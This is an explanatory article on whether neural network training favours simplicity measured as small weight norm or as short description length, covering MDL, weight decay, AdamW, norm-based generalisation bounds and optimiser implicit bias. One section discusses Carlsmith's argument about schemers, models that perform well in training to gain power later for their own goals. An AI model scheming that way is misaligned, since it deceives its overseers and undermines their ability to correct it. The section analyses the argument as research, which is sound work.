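# Weight norm as a measure of simplicity in neural networks, compared with description length

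## What are the two notions of simplicity, and why does it matter which one training prefers?

Description length and weight norm are two measures of how simple a neural network is. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network, or the function it computes, in a fixed code. Weight norm is the overall magnitude of the network's weights. Both are used to explain why a network that fits its training data often does well on new data too, and writers who call a network "simple" do not always say which they mean. The two measures can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

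### Simplicity as a short description

Anyone who learns from examples has to choose among explanations that fit equally well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects 4 next, although a street numbered by the primes would also fit what he has seen and would continue with 5. Occam's razor, the maxim of keeping the simplest theory consistent with the observations, favours 4. But the maxim includes no measure of simplicity, so it cannot settle harder cases.

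Description length is one measure of simplicity. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three strings of 10,000 bits each. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and with very high probability no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, with no further pattern. That imbalance alone allows it to be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits, by the standard entropy formula. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, which is why Grünwald treats learning as a form of compression.

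How short a description can be depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of this dependence by taking the language of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

which is the length ℓ(p), in bits, of the shortest program p that makes the fixed universal machine U print x. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program for one machine will run on the other behind a fixed translator. The definition carries over to functions: K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Grünwald points to two practical drawbacks. No program can work out K for every input. And when the data set is small, the constant may exceed the differences one cares about, so that an arbitrary choice of programming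 language decides which hypothesis comes out simplest.

A measure of complexity becomes a rule for learning once it determines a prior, the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive. The usual choice, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, gives a hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and the data must be 1,024 times as probable under it for the two to end up with equal weight. Solomonoff's own construction runs a universal machine on coin flips and takes the probability that it outputs x. Every program p of length ℓ(p) that outputs x contributes 2^(−ℓ(p)), and since the shortest programs dominate the sum, the total is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

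In practice, people replace K with a code they can compute. Grünwald's two-part version picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. This is the same as maximising 2^(−L(H)) × P(D|H), the prior weight times the fit. If several hypotheses predict the data perfectly, L(D|H) is zero for each, so L(H) alone ranks them.

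For a neural network, H is a list of numbers, which can be encoded in many ways. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that one can put any prior on a network's weights, and that this choice determines which networks have short descriptions. A network's description length therefore depends on the code chosen.

### Many settings of the weights fit the same data

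A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and repeats this over several layers. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so SGD moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

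Models with the same low training loss can give very different outputs on new inputs. Grünwald notes that a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through any n points, and infinitely many polynomials of higher degree do too. An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example, as these polynomials pass through every point. For example, a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have a single training example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 interpolates, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1002, −1000). On the new input (1, 0), these three models return 1, 2 and 1002.

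Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that large networks can memorise even random noise. Fitting the data therefore does not show that a network has found a pattern in it.

A small experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows why the choice matters. They trained three Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. All three reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Two started from random weights, one trained on the ordinary loss and the other trained to minimise a description length. On test strings outside the range of lengths seen in training, they scored 56.4% and 60.4% respectively, not far above guessing. The third started from weights that the researchers had compiled from a hand-written program, and it scored 100% on the same test. The measured description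 length of its weights was about 870 bits, compared with 2.8 million for the randomly started network trained on the same objective.

A short solution that generalised existed, but the training loss did not favour it. The optimiser failed to find it even when the objective rewarded shortness directly, which counts against assuming that training will find a short solution whenever one exists. This is one toy task, and a better optimiser might have done better. Still, something other than fit has to select among interpolating solutions, and the candidates include the starting point, the optimiser's tendencies and any extra term designers add to the training rule.

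### Simplicity as small weights

The most common extra term acts on the size of the weights. The L2 norm of a network with weights w₁, …, wₙ is

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

the ordinary length of the list of weights as a vector. In the two-weight model the three solutions have norms of about 1.41, 2 and 1,416, and the smallest belongs to (1, 1), which spreads the work evenly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* regards penalties of this general kind, which curve-fitters have long used to avoid over-complicated curves, as versions of Occam's razor made for particular problems, whereas Kolmogorov's measure is meant to be universal.

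There are two ways to build a preference for small norm into training. One adds a penalty, so that training minimises

loss(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λw, and a step of plain SGD becomes

w ← w − η(∇loss(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇loss(w).

Weight decay, shown on the right-hand side, gets the same result by shrinking every weight by the fraction ηλ and then taking the usual step on the loss alone. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that under plain SGD the two methods take identical steps once one converts between their coefficients. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this already fails when SGD uses momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running total of past gradients.

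It fails more seriously under Adam, an adaptive optimiser, which gives each weight its own step size. For every weight Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight in proportion to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones thus end up taking steps of similar size. Now suppose the loss includes the L2 penalty. Leaving aside the penalty's own effect on the running averages, the step is, in the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses,

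w ← w − η(m + λw)/(√v + ε).

The pull towards zero is now also divided by √v. If two weights are the same size but their gradients are typically about 1 and about 0.01, the penalty unintentionally shrinks the weight with the larger gradients a hundred times more slowly.

AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, takes the decay out of the division:

w ← w − η(update + λw), with update = m/(√v + ε).

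Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction per step, regardless of its past gradients. On two sets of small images, this version cut Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. AdamW has since become the main optimiser for pre-training language models, according to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), which gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ. Comparisons between papers can mislead, because software libraries long used the name "weight decay" for the L2 penalty. The version above also multiplies the decay by the base learning rate, while Loshchilov and Hutter's own algorithm does not, so the same value of λ produces a different amount of decay in each.

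Training with AdamW roughly favours small norm, but the norm need not be exactly the L2 norm, and AdamW does not quite minimise the loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖². Loshchilov and Hutter work out a simplified case in which the optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a fixed number sᵢ. Equal decay on all weights then corresponds to a penalty on the sum of sᵢwᵢ², because the gradient of that penalty is proportional to sᵢwᵢ, and dividing by sᵢ leaves a pull proportional to wᵢ. Weights with a history of large gradients have a large sᵢ, so they are penalised more heavily for their size than they would be under a plain L2 penalty. Real Adam changes its divisors at every step, so this result is only a guide to intuition. The plain squared penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation, as the prior belief that weights follow a bell curve around zero, and Musat observes that decoupled decay, the kind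 AdamW uses, breaks this interpretation.

### One large weight against a thousand small ones

Two made-up networks show how the two measures differ. One has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1000. The other has a thousand non-zero weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, with its sign chosen by coin toss.

The single weight gives a norm of 1000. Written in binary, 1000 takes ten digits, so this network's description consists of those ten bits plus a fixed overhead for specifying where the weight goes and how to read it. The network with a thousand weights has a norm of √(1000 × 0.0001), or about 0.32, some three thousand times smaller. But its description has to include the thousand signs, which came from coin tosses and so almost certainly can't be encoded in much less than a thousand bits. The network with one weight is therefore much simpler by description length but far more complex by norm.

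Making all thousand signs in the example positive shortens the description to "a thousand copies of 0.01" but leaves the norm unchanged. Replacing the single weight of 1000 with a weight of 1 reduces the norm a thousandfold but shortens the description by only a handful of bits. The norm depends only on the weights' magnitudes, while description length depends mostly on their pattern, and on magnitude only through the number of digits.

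The made-up pair compares two lists of weights, and its lesson may not carry over to functions. Many different lists compute the same function, and a long, arbitrary list may compute something trivial, for instance if most of its weights feed into units that never affect the output. For a function f, the fair comparison is between K(f) and the smallest norm of any network that computes f. These need not disagree. Musat proves that they rise together as functions become more complex for one class of networks, those that apply the same layers in a loop and store their weights at a fixed precision. Whether the two measures disagree in a given case, as they do for the made-up pair, depends on the architecture, on how finely the weights can vary and on the task.

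### Why the measure matters for scheming

The distinction matters for an argument about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version with two premises. The first is that a very wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than any goal that would make a model behave well for other reasons. The second is that training favours simplicity. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this second premise are often vague, and separates "re-writing simplicity", the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, from "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of weights the network uses to implement the algorithm. Neither is weight norm, and both would probably rank the network with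 one weight of 1000 as the simpler of the pair, whereas weight decay favours the other network. Weight decay is among the best-documented pressures towards any kind of simplicity in ordinary training, and researchers credit it with grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its data. But if the second premise rests on weight decay, schemers' goals must also be simpler in weight norm, and a count of bits or parameters does not establish that.

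## How can the size of the weights measure what a network is able to fit?

Large networks can fit even random noise, so researchers who study generalisation look for ways to limit capacity, the range of functions that a learner can choose from. The obvious way is to limit the number of weights, but for many networks, capping the total size of the weights also limits capacity, however many weights there are.

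### A bound that does not count the weights

The classical measure of capacity is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. The known bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so they guarantee good generalisation only when the training set is large compared with the network. In practice, networks often generalised well with far fewer training examples than weights. Bartlett (1996) offered an explanation in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*.

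He considers a network with a single output h(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. He asks for more than the right sign. The output should also lie at least γ away from zero, which is the two-class version of a margin. In place of the VC dimension he uses the fat-shattering dimension, d, the size of the largest set of points that the functions can label in every way with room to spare. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every function in the class then satisfies

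error on new examples < (share of training examples with margin below γ) + √[(2/m)(d·L + ln(4/δ))],

where L is a product of two logarithms that grow slowly with m, and d allows for room of γ/16. Take a two-layer network with n inputs, whose hidden units have outputs that stay within fixed limits, and whose output weights have absolute values that add up to at most A. For this network d is at most about A²n/γ², ignoring logarithms.

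The first term is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or only barely right. The second allows for the many functions that training could have chosen, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The quantity δ, the chance of drawing a misleading training set, has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. The ratio A/γ matters much more. Doubling A at the same margin quadruples d, so keeping the second term the same takes about four times as many examples. Halving every output weight does not improve the bound, because it halves the margins too. A weight norm is therefore informative only relative to the margin, which gradient training on the usual classification losses also tends to enlarge. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound, so d stays finite even with unlimited units, when the VC dimension is infinite.

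Bartlett took this as support for weight decay, but his result gets much weaker as networks get deeper. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, the second term for a network of ℓ layers grows as (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2), for some constant c. In a five-layer network, doubling A multiplies that term by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the approach to the L2 norm of the whole network. Their networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) when their weighted input is z. A cap on the L2 norm limits capacity at any width, but it only just does so. Suppose one adds up the weights' p-th powers, with p greater than 2, in a network of three or more layers. One can then replace a unit with many copies and average their outputs, which leaves the function unchanged and lowers the norm. With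 enough copies, a network of arbitrarily small norm fits any number of points. Even for L2, capacity at a given norm can grow exponentially with depth, and no better proof will remove that. (Musat reaches norm bounds by another route, through description length.)

### Adding up the paths

The L2 norm has an awkward property in ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function exactly as it was, but changes the norm. Neyshabur and colleagues introduced a measure without this defect, the path norm. In its simplest version it is

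path norm = Σ over all input-to-output paths of |w₁| × |w₂| × … × |w_k|,

where w₁, …, w_k are the weights along the path.

For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units might compute

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − 4·max(0, x₂).

Suppose a small network with two inputs and two hidden units has three paths with non-zero weights. The path from x₁ through the first unit contributes 2 × 3 = 6, the path from x₂ through the first unit 1 × 3 = 3, and the path from x₂ through the second unit 1 × 4 = 4. The path norm is the sum of these products, 13, and the squared L2 norm is 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 16 = 31. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the path norm at 13 but raises the squared L2 norm to about 517.

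Large weights that lead nowhere add nothing to the path norm either. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that it limits capacity without reference to width. Their bound is on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match labels assigned by coin toss. For two layers, D inputs and input values no larger than X, it is at most

4 × (path norm) × X × √(log(2D)/m).

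Each further layer doubles the constant.

The two norms also differ in how they count the weights of shared units. If several later units take input from the same hidden unit, the path norm counts that hidden unit's incoming weights once for every path that runs through them, while the L2 norm counts them only once. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the path norm therefore gives no incentive to share units, since some network with the smallest possible path norm has every hidden unit feeding just one later unit. They regard this as a serious drawback because the appeal of deep networks is that many later computations can use the same general features.

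### Why weight decay penalises products of weights

In a two-layer network, weight decay turns out to penalise something very close to the path norm. Take one hidden unit with a single input, incoming weight b and outgoing weight a. The unit's effect on the output depends on the product c = ab (and on the sign of b, which rescaling does not change), so a and b can vary as long as their product stays at c. Since

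a² + b² = (|a| − |b|)² + 2|ab|,

and the squared term cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|c|. It equals 2|c| when |a| = |b| = √|c|. For c = 6, the weights 6 and 1 give 37, the weights 3 and 2 give 13, and two weights of √6 give the minimum, 12.

A network that minimises the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² must have balanced units, because otherwise rescaling a unit could reduce the penalty without changing the loss. At the minimum, the penalty is therefore λ times the sum of |c| over the hidden units. With one input, this sum is exactly the path norm. With several inputs, Neyshabur and colleagues' version of the argument replaces |b| with the Euclidean length of the unit's incoming weights. In the example above, this gives 3 × √5 + 4 × 1, or about 10.7, instead of 13. Rebalancing that network would reduce its squared norm from 31 to about 21.4.

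The penalty no longer contains squares, which changes what it favours. In the earlier one-layer model, a small norm meant spreading the work over the two weights. In a two-layer network, replacing one unit with c = 6 by two identical units with c = 3 gives a penalty of 6 + 6 = 12, the same as before, so spreading a computation over duplicate units does not reduce the penalty.

### What a function costs

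The same sum can be read as a property of the function rather than of the weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost of a function as half the smallest squared norm of any two-layer ReLU network that computes it, or comes arbitrarily close to it, with no limit on the number of hidden units. For a function of one variable they prove that

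cost(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, counting increases and decreases alike. A hidden unit is flat on one side of its threshold and has slope ±c on the other, so it bends the function by |c| at one point. The |c|'s must therefore add up to at least the function's total bending. The second expression covers functions such as f(x) = x, which has no bends but still takes two units to build, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), with |c|'s that add up to 2. The formula assumes that the penalty leaves out the biases, the constants that set each unit's threshold. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the biases would change the result substantially.

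Two tent-shaped functions can both rise from 0 to 1 and return to 0 but have different norm penalties. The gentle one takes a distance of 10 to rise and 10 to fall, so its slope goes from 0 to 0.1 to −0.1 and back to 0. Its penalty is the sum of these changes in slope, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The spike rises and falls over a distance of 0.01 each way, so its slopes are ±100 and its penalty is 400. Both functions take three hidden units, so counting units or weights does not distinguish them, but the spike's penalty is a thousand times larger. Rounding off the corners does not change the penalty as long as the steepest slopes stay the same.

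This also shows how a cap on the norm restricts what a network can fit. Suppose ten points are spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and labelled alternately 0 and 1. If straight lines join neighbouring points, no other fit has a smaller total change in slope, as Savarese and colleagues prove for any data of this kind. The slopes are ±9, and the slope changes by 18 at each of the eight interior points, for a total of 144. With eleven points the total is 180, and with a hundred it is 19,404. A network limited to a total of 144 cannot fit the eleven-point pattern even with a million hidden units, although it can fit any number of points that lie on a gentle curve.

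Minimizing the norm rules out needless wiggles, but it usually doesn't determine a single function. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using a small norm penalty, and both reached the minimum norm of 4.35 with visibly different functions. This can happen because a slope that changes gradually in one direction over an interval requires the same norm as one that makes the whole change at a corner.

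The formula is harder to picture with more inputs. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) expresses the weight norm needed to represent a function through integrals of a high-order derivative over all the flat slices of the input space. The order of the derivative rises with the number of inputs, and so does the smoothness that guarantees a finite norm is enough. Both results apply to networks with a single hidden layer.

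### Do smaller norms predict better generalisation?

The theorems suggest training many networks and checking whether the ones with smaller norms generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two sets of small images. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser) and trained each network until its loss fell to the same threshold. They then compared 40 complexity measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new data and error on the training data.

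Their basic score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 if it reverses the order and 0 if the two are unrelated. A high score can be misleading because a setting such as depth might affect both the measure and the gap. So they also scored each measure on groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. A hypothetical measure based only on a network's depth would get 0.362 on the basic score but only 0.11 on the controlled one.

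Many of the norm-based measures predicted generalisation poorly, and some correlated negatively with it, especially when the training procedure injected randomness. A measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation. A layer's spectral norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch an input. Measures of sharpness, roughly how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best.

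This does not contradict the theorems, because a bound gives only an upper limit on the error. Jiang and colleagues note that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for modern networks, meaning that they permit an error of 100%. When the bounds for two networks are both vacuous, either network can have the lower true error. The experiment does undermine the common inference that, of two networks from different training runs, the one with the smaller norm will probably generalise better. It is weaker evidence about what happens when training itself pushes the norm down with everything else unchanged. Jiang and colleagues chose not to test measures by adding them as penalties, partly because the optimiser has regularising tendencies of its own that nobody can switch off.

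*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) proposes judging a measure by whether it predicts generalisation across a range of environments, not just on average, and evaluates 24 measures this way on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. *Position* (2025), which argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, tracked the path norm of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Small changes to the optimiser or learning rate could switch the path norm's curve between monotone and U-shaped. This is worrying because the path norm is often considered the best norm-based measure for ReLU networks.

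Some tests of "path norm" also measure a different quantity. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) calls exact path norms intractable at scale and substitutes the sum of the logarithms of the layers' norms. That sum ignores how the weights connect, which the path norm is meant to capture. For a plain ReLU network without biases, the exact path norm is easy to compute by replacing each weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1 and reading off the output. For the small network above, this gives 3 × (2 + 1) + 4 × 1 = 13.

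### Norms that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a different problem. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer to recognise handwritten digits, using SGD on one example at a time. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10, so that the margin was comparable across training sets of different sizes.

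With m training examples, test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds also divide by √m, which can offset some growth in the norm, but here the growth was too fast and the bounds rose as m^0.68 or faster. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and made the bounds nearly five times larger. Some growth is expected whenever a network has to fit finer detail in extra data, as in the alternating example. Earlier work on kernel methods had attributed the growth to noisy labels, but Nagarajan and Kolter observed it without adding label noise.

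Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem with these bounds to uniform convergence, the technique used to prove them. A uniform-convergence bound requires that, on a typical training set, training error and true error be close for every function in a class at once, including functions that training would have produced from other data. They construct cases where this fails even for the smallest possible class, which contains only functions that gradient descent learns and whose test error is at most ε. Each learned function is right almost everywhere but has tiny regions of error. For each function, there is an ordinary-looking sample that falls inside those regions, where the function does terribly. Even the tightest uniform-convergence bound on the error is then at least 1 − ε, although the true error never exceeds ε.

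The argument convincingly counters the hope that a smaller norm-based class will eventually explain generalisation in networks trained without a penalty. It is weaker for networks trained with weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation, and they report that the bounds behave better with larger batches.

### Double descent measured by norm

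The case for measuring capacity by norm rather than parameter count has become stronger in simple models. In double descent, test error falls as a model gets more parameters, rises to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The second fall is hard to explain if the number of parameters measures capacity. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses double descent in linear regression and in random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer.

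Near the peak in test error, interpolation requires very large weights. Adding parameters beyond that point allows more interpolating solutions, and the smallest norm among them falls. In the random-feature model, test error falls almost linearly with this norm. When test error is plotted against the norm, the second descent follows the ordinary pattern in which lower capacity goes with lower error.

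But the norm does not determine the error on its own. Models on either side of the peak can have the same norm, and in the random-feature model the larger one then has the lower error. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Wang and colleagues' formulas instead give the smaller model the lower error. With a true weight vector of squared length 10, noise variance 1 and a fitted squared norm of 20, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is 10 for the smaller model and about 11.7 for the larger. A smaller norm can also mean a higher error. In the same example, the larger model's error rises once its squared norm drops below 9, because the model then misses part of the signal. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the L2 norm is the best measure of capacity.

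Their results answer an objection based on counting parameters better than they answer the objections of Jiang and colleagues or of Nagarajan and Kolter. The main results assume a solution that either has minimum norm or minimises a loss with an L2 penalty, which removes the variation between optimisers that undermined norm measures in deep networks. *Position* points out that such variation matters even in linear regression, because the way a given norm changes with the amount of data depends on which norm the fitted solution minimises.

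## Which interpolating solution does training choose?

Even without weight decay, training reaches a particular interpolating solution. For a one-layer model with squared error, a short calculation shows which one. The solution depends on the loss, the optimizer and the number of layers.

### Squared error and the solution nearest the start

Take a linear model w·x that has more weights than training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. Its gradient is

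∇loss(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs at every step. Call the point where gradient descent converges w*. Any other interpolating solution is w* + u, where u·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, since the outputs on those inputs have to stay the same. That puts u at right angles to w*, and Pythagoras gives

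‖w* + u‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖u‖².

So w* is the minimum-norm solution, although the loss contains no term for the norm.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) uses a model with three weights and a single training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the target is 3, so the interpolating solutions form the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so weights that start at zero rise together and stop at (1, 1, 1), which has norm √3, or about 1.73. Another interpolating solution, (3, 0, 0), has norm 3.

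The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (2, 0, −2), it adds 1 to each weight and stops at (3, 1, −1), with norm 3.32. In general it stops at the solution nearest its start. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) credit several earlier papers with this result. Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. The loss in the example never changes the differences between the weights, so decay gradually shrinks those differences to zero. Musat trained the model with weight decay from four starting points, and each run went first to the plane and then straight towards (1, 1, 1). Explanations of grokking also describe this movement. Weight decay makes the fit slightly less accurate. If training minimises the squared error plus λ‖w‖², each weight ends at 3/(3 + λ), or 0.97 for λ = 0.1.

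The minimum-norm solution adds new triples of numbers correctly because addition happens to weight its inputs equally. If the true rule had been "three times the first number", the same example would have produced the same weights, which would give wrong answers on most new inputs.

### Classification and the largest margin

With two classes labelled y = ±1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w·x) is the margin. This loss is positive for every finite z. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w gives every example a positive margin. Doubling that w doubles the margins and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the norm grows without limit during training, so the useful question is which direction the weights approach.

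Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction with the largest margin for weights of a given L2 length. When margins are large, each example's share of the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−z), where z is its margin, so an example with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary and push the boundary away from them. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that the starting point has no effect on the final direction, unlike in regression. But the direction converges very slowly and keeps changing long after the loss has become tiny.

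Finding the direction with the largest margin is the same problem as finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, because one can rescale any separating w until its smallest margin is exactly 1. Gradient descent therefore still favours a small norm relative to the margin, even though the norm itself rises throughout training.

Lyu and Li extend the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A plain ReLU network without biases qualifies, with L equal to its number of layers. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss and its multiclass version, cross-entropy, do. Training must also have already made the loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The proof for ReLU networks assumes infinitely small training steps, and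 for steps of ordinary size it requires a smooth network.

Under these conditions, Lyu and Li track the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖^L and prove that a smoothed version of this ratio never falls. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum (the KKT conditions) in the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to every margin being at least 1.

These conditions guarantee the largest margin for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. Lyu and Li say that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent on a deep network does not reach the largest margin.

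Progress is also slow. The norm grows like (log t)^(1/L) with the number of steps t, so the norm of a four-layer network grows by only about 19% between a thousand steps and a million. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell made the margin six to seven times larger over a similar number of passes.

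Language-model training generally doesn't meet the separability condition, because the same words can precede different continuations in the training text and no network can rank both first. The margin theorems are therefore only indirect evidence about language models.

### A vanishing penalty leads to the same direction

Lyu and Li also report earlier results showing that as the strength λ of an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the weights that minimise the penalised loss approaches the one with the largest margin. This holds for both linear logistic regression and homogeneous networks. In the linear case, this happens because the loss is roughly e^(−γr) for weights of length r in a direction whose margin at unit length is γ. A small λ allows a large r, and at large r the direction with the largest γ has a far lower loss than other directions.

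The penalty keeps the norm finite. With a single weight and a loss of e^(−w), the penalised loss is smallest where e^(−w) = λw, so w ≈ 1.7 for λ = 0.1, 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 11.4 for λ = 0.000001. Reducing λ by a factor of 100,000 makes the weight less than seven times as large. In deep networks, however, the result applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not find.

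### Each optimizer has its own norm

The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures the size of a step. If size is L2 length, the direction is the negative gradient. If size is the largest entry of the step, steepest descent moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. Adam approximates this because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. If size is the spectral norm, steepest descent keeps the directions in which the gradient matrix acts but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so that it acts equally strongly along each of them. Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that has attracted wide interest for language-model training, approximates this step.

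In a made-up example, a 2 × 2 weight matrix classifies an input matrix by multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products. The only training example is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), labeled positive. Every gradient is then a multiple of that input matrix, so each optimizer, starting from zero, moves in a single direction. The table shows each result scaled to a margin of 1.

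| Update rule | Rows of the weight matrix | L2 norm | Largest weight | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) | 0.316 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Sign of the gradient (idealised Adam) | (0.167, 0.167), (0.167, 0.167) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Idealised Muon | (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each rule gives the smallest value of its own norm but not of the other two. The resulting classifiers also differ, returning 0.2, 0.33 and 0 on a new input with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

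*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with many layers. With Adam, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the largest single weight. With Muon, the margin is relative to the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. The proofs assume that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the weights converges. They cover ReLU networks only if the gradients stabilize in a way that did not seem to happen in the paper's ReLU experiments.

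Those experiments trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. A simple method based on the gradient's sign reached the largest margin relative to the largest weight, followed by Adam. The pattern also held for ReLU, which is not smooth. This suggests that the result may not depend on the proof's smoothness assumption.

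These proofs idealise the optimizers, and the details they omit can change which solution training chooses. In practice, Muon divides the gradient matrix by its L2 norm plus a small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁷, and then approximately equalises the singular values with five rounds of a polynomial formula. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that in linear classification, given a small enough learning rate, this version converges to the same L2 largest-margin direction as gradient descent. Late in training the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the division no longer normalises it. The polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so the update becomes roughly a multiple of the gradient.

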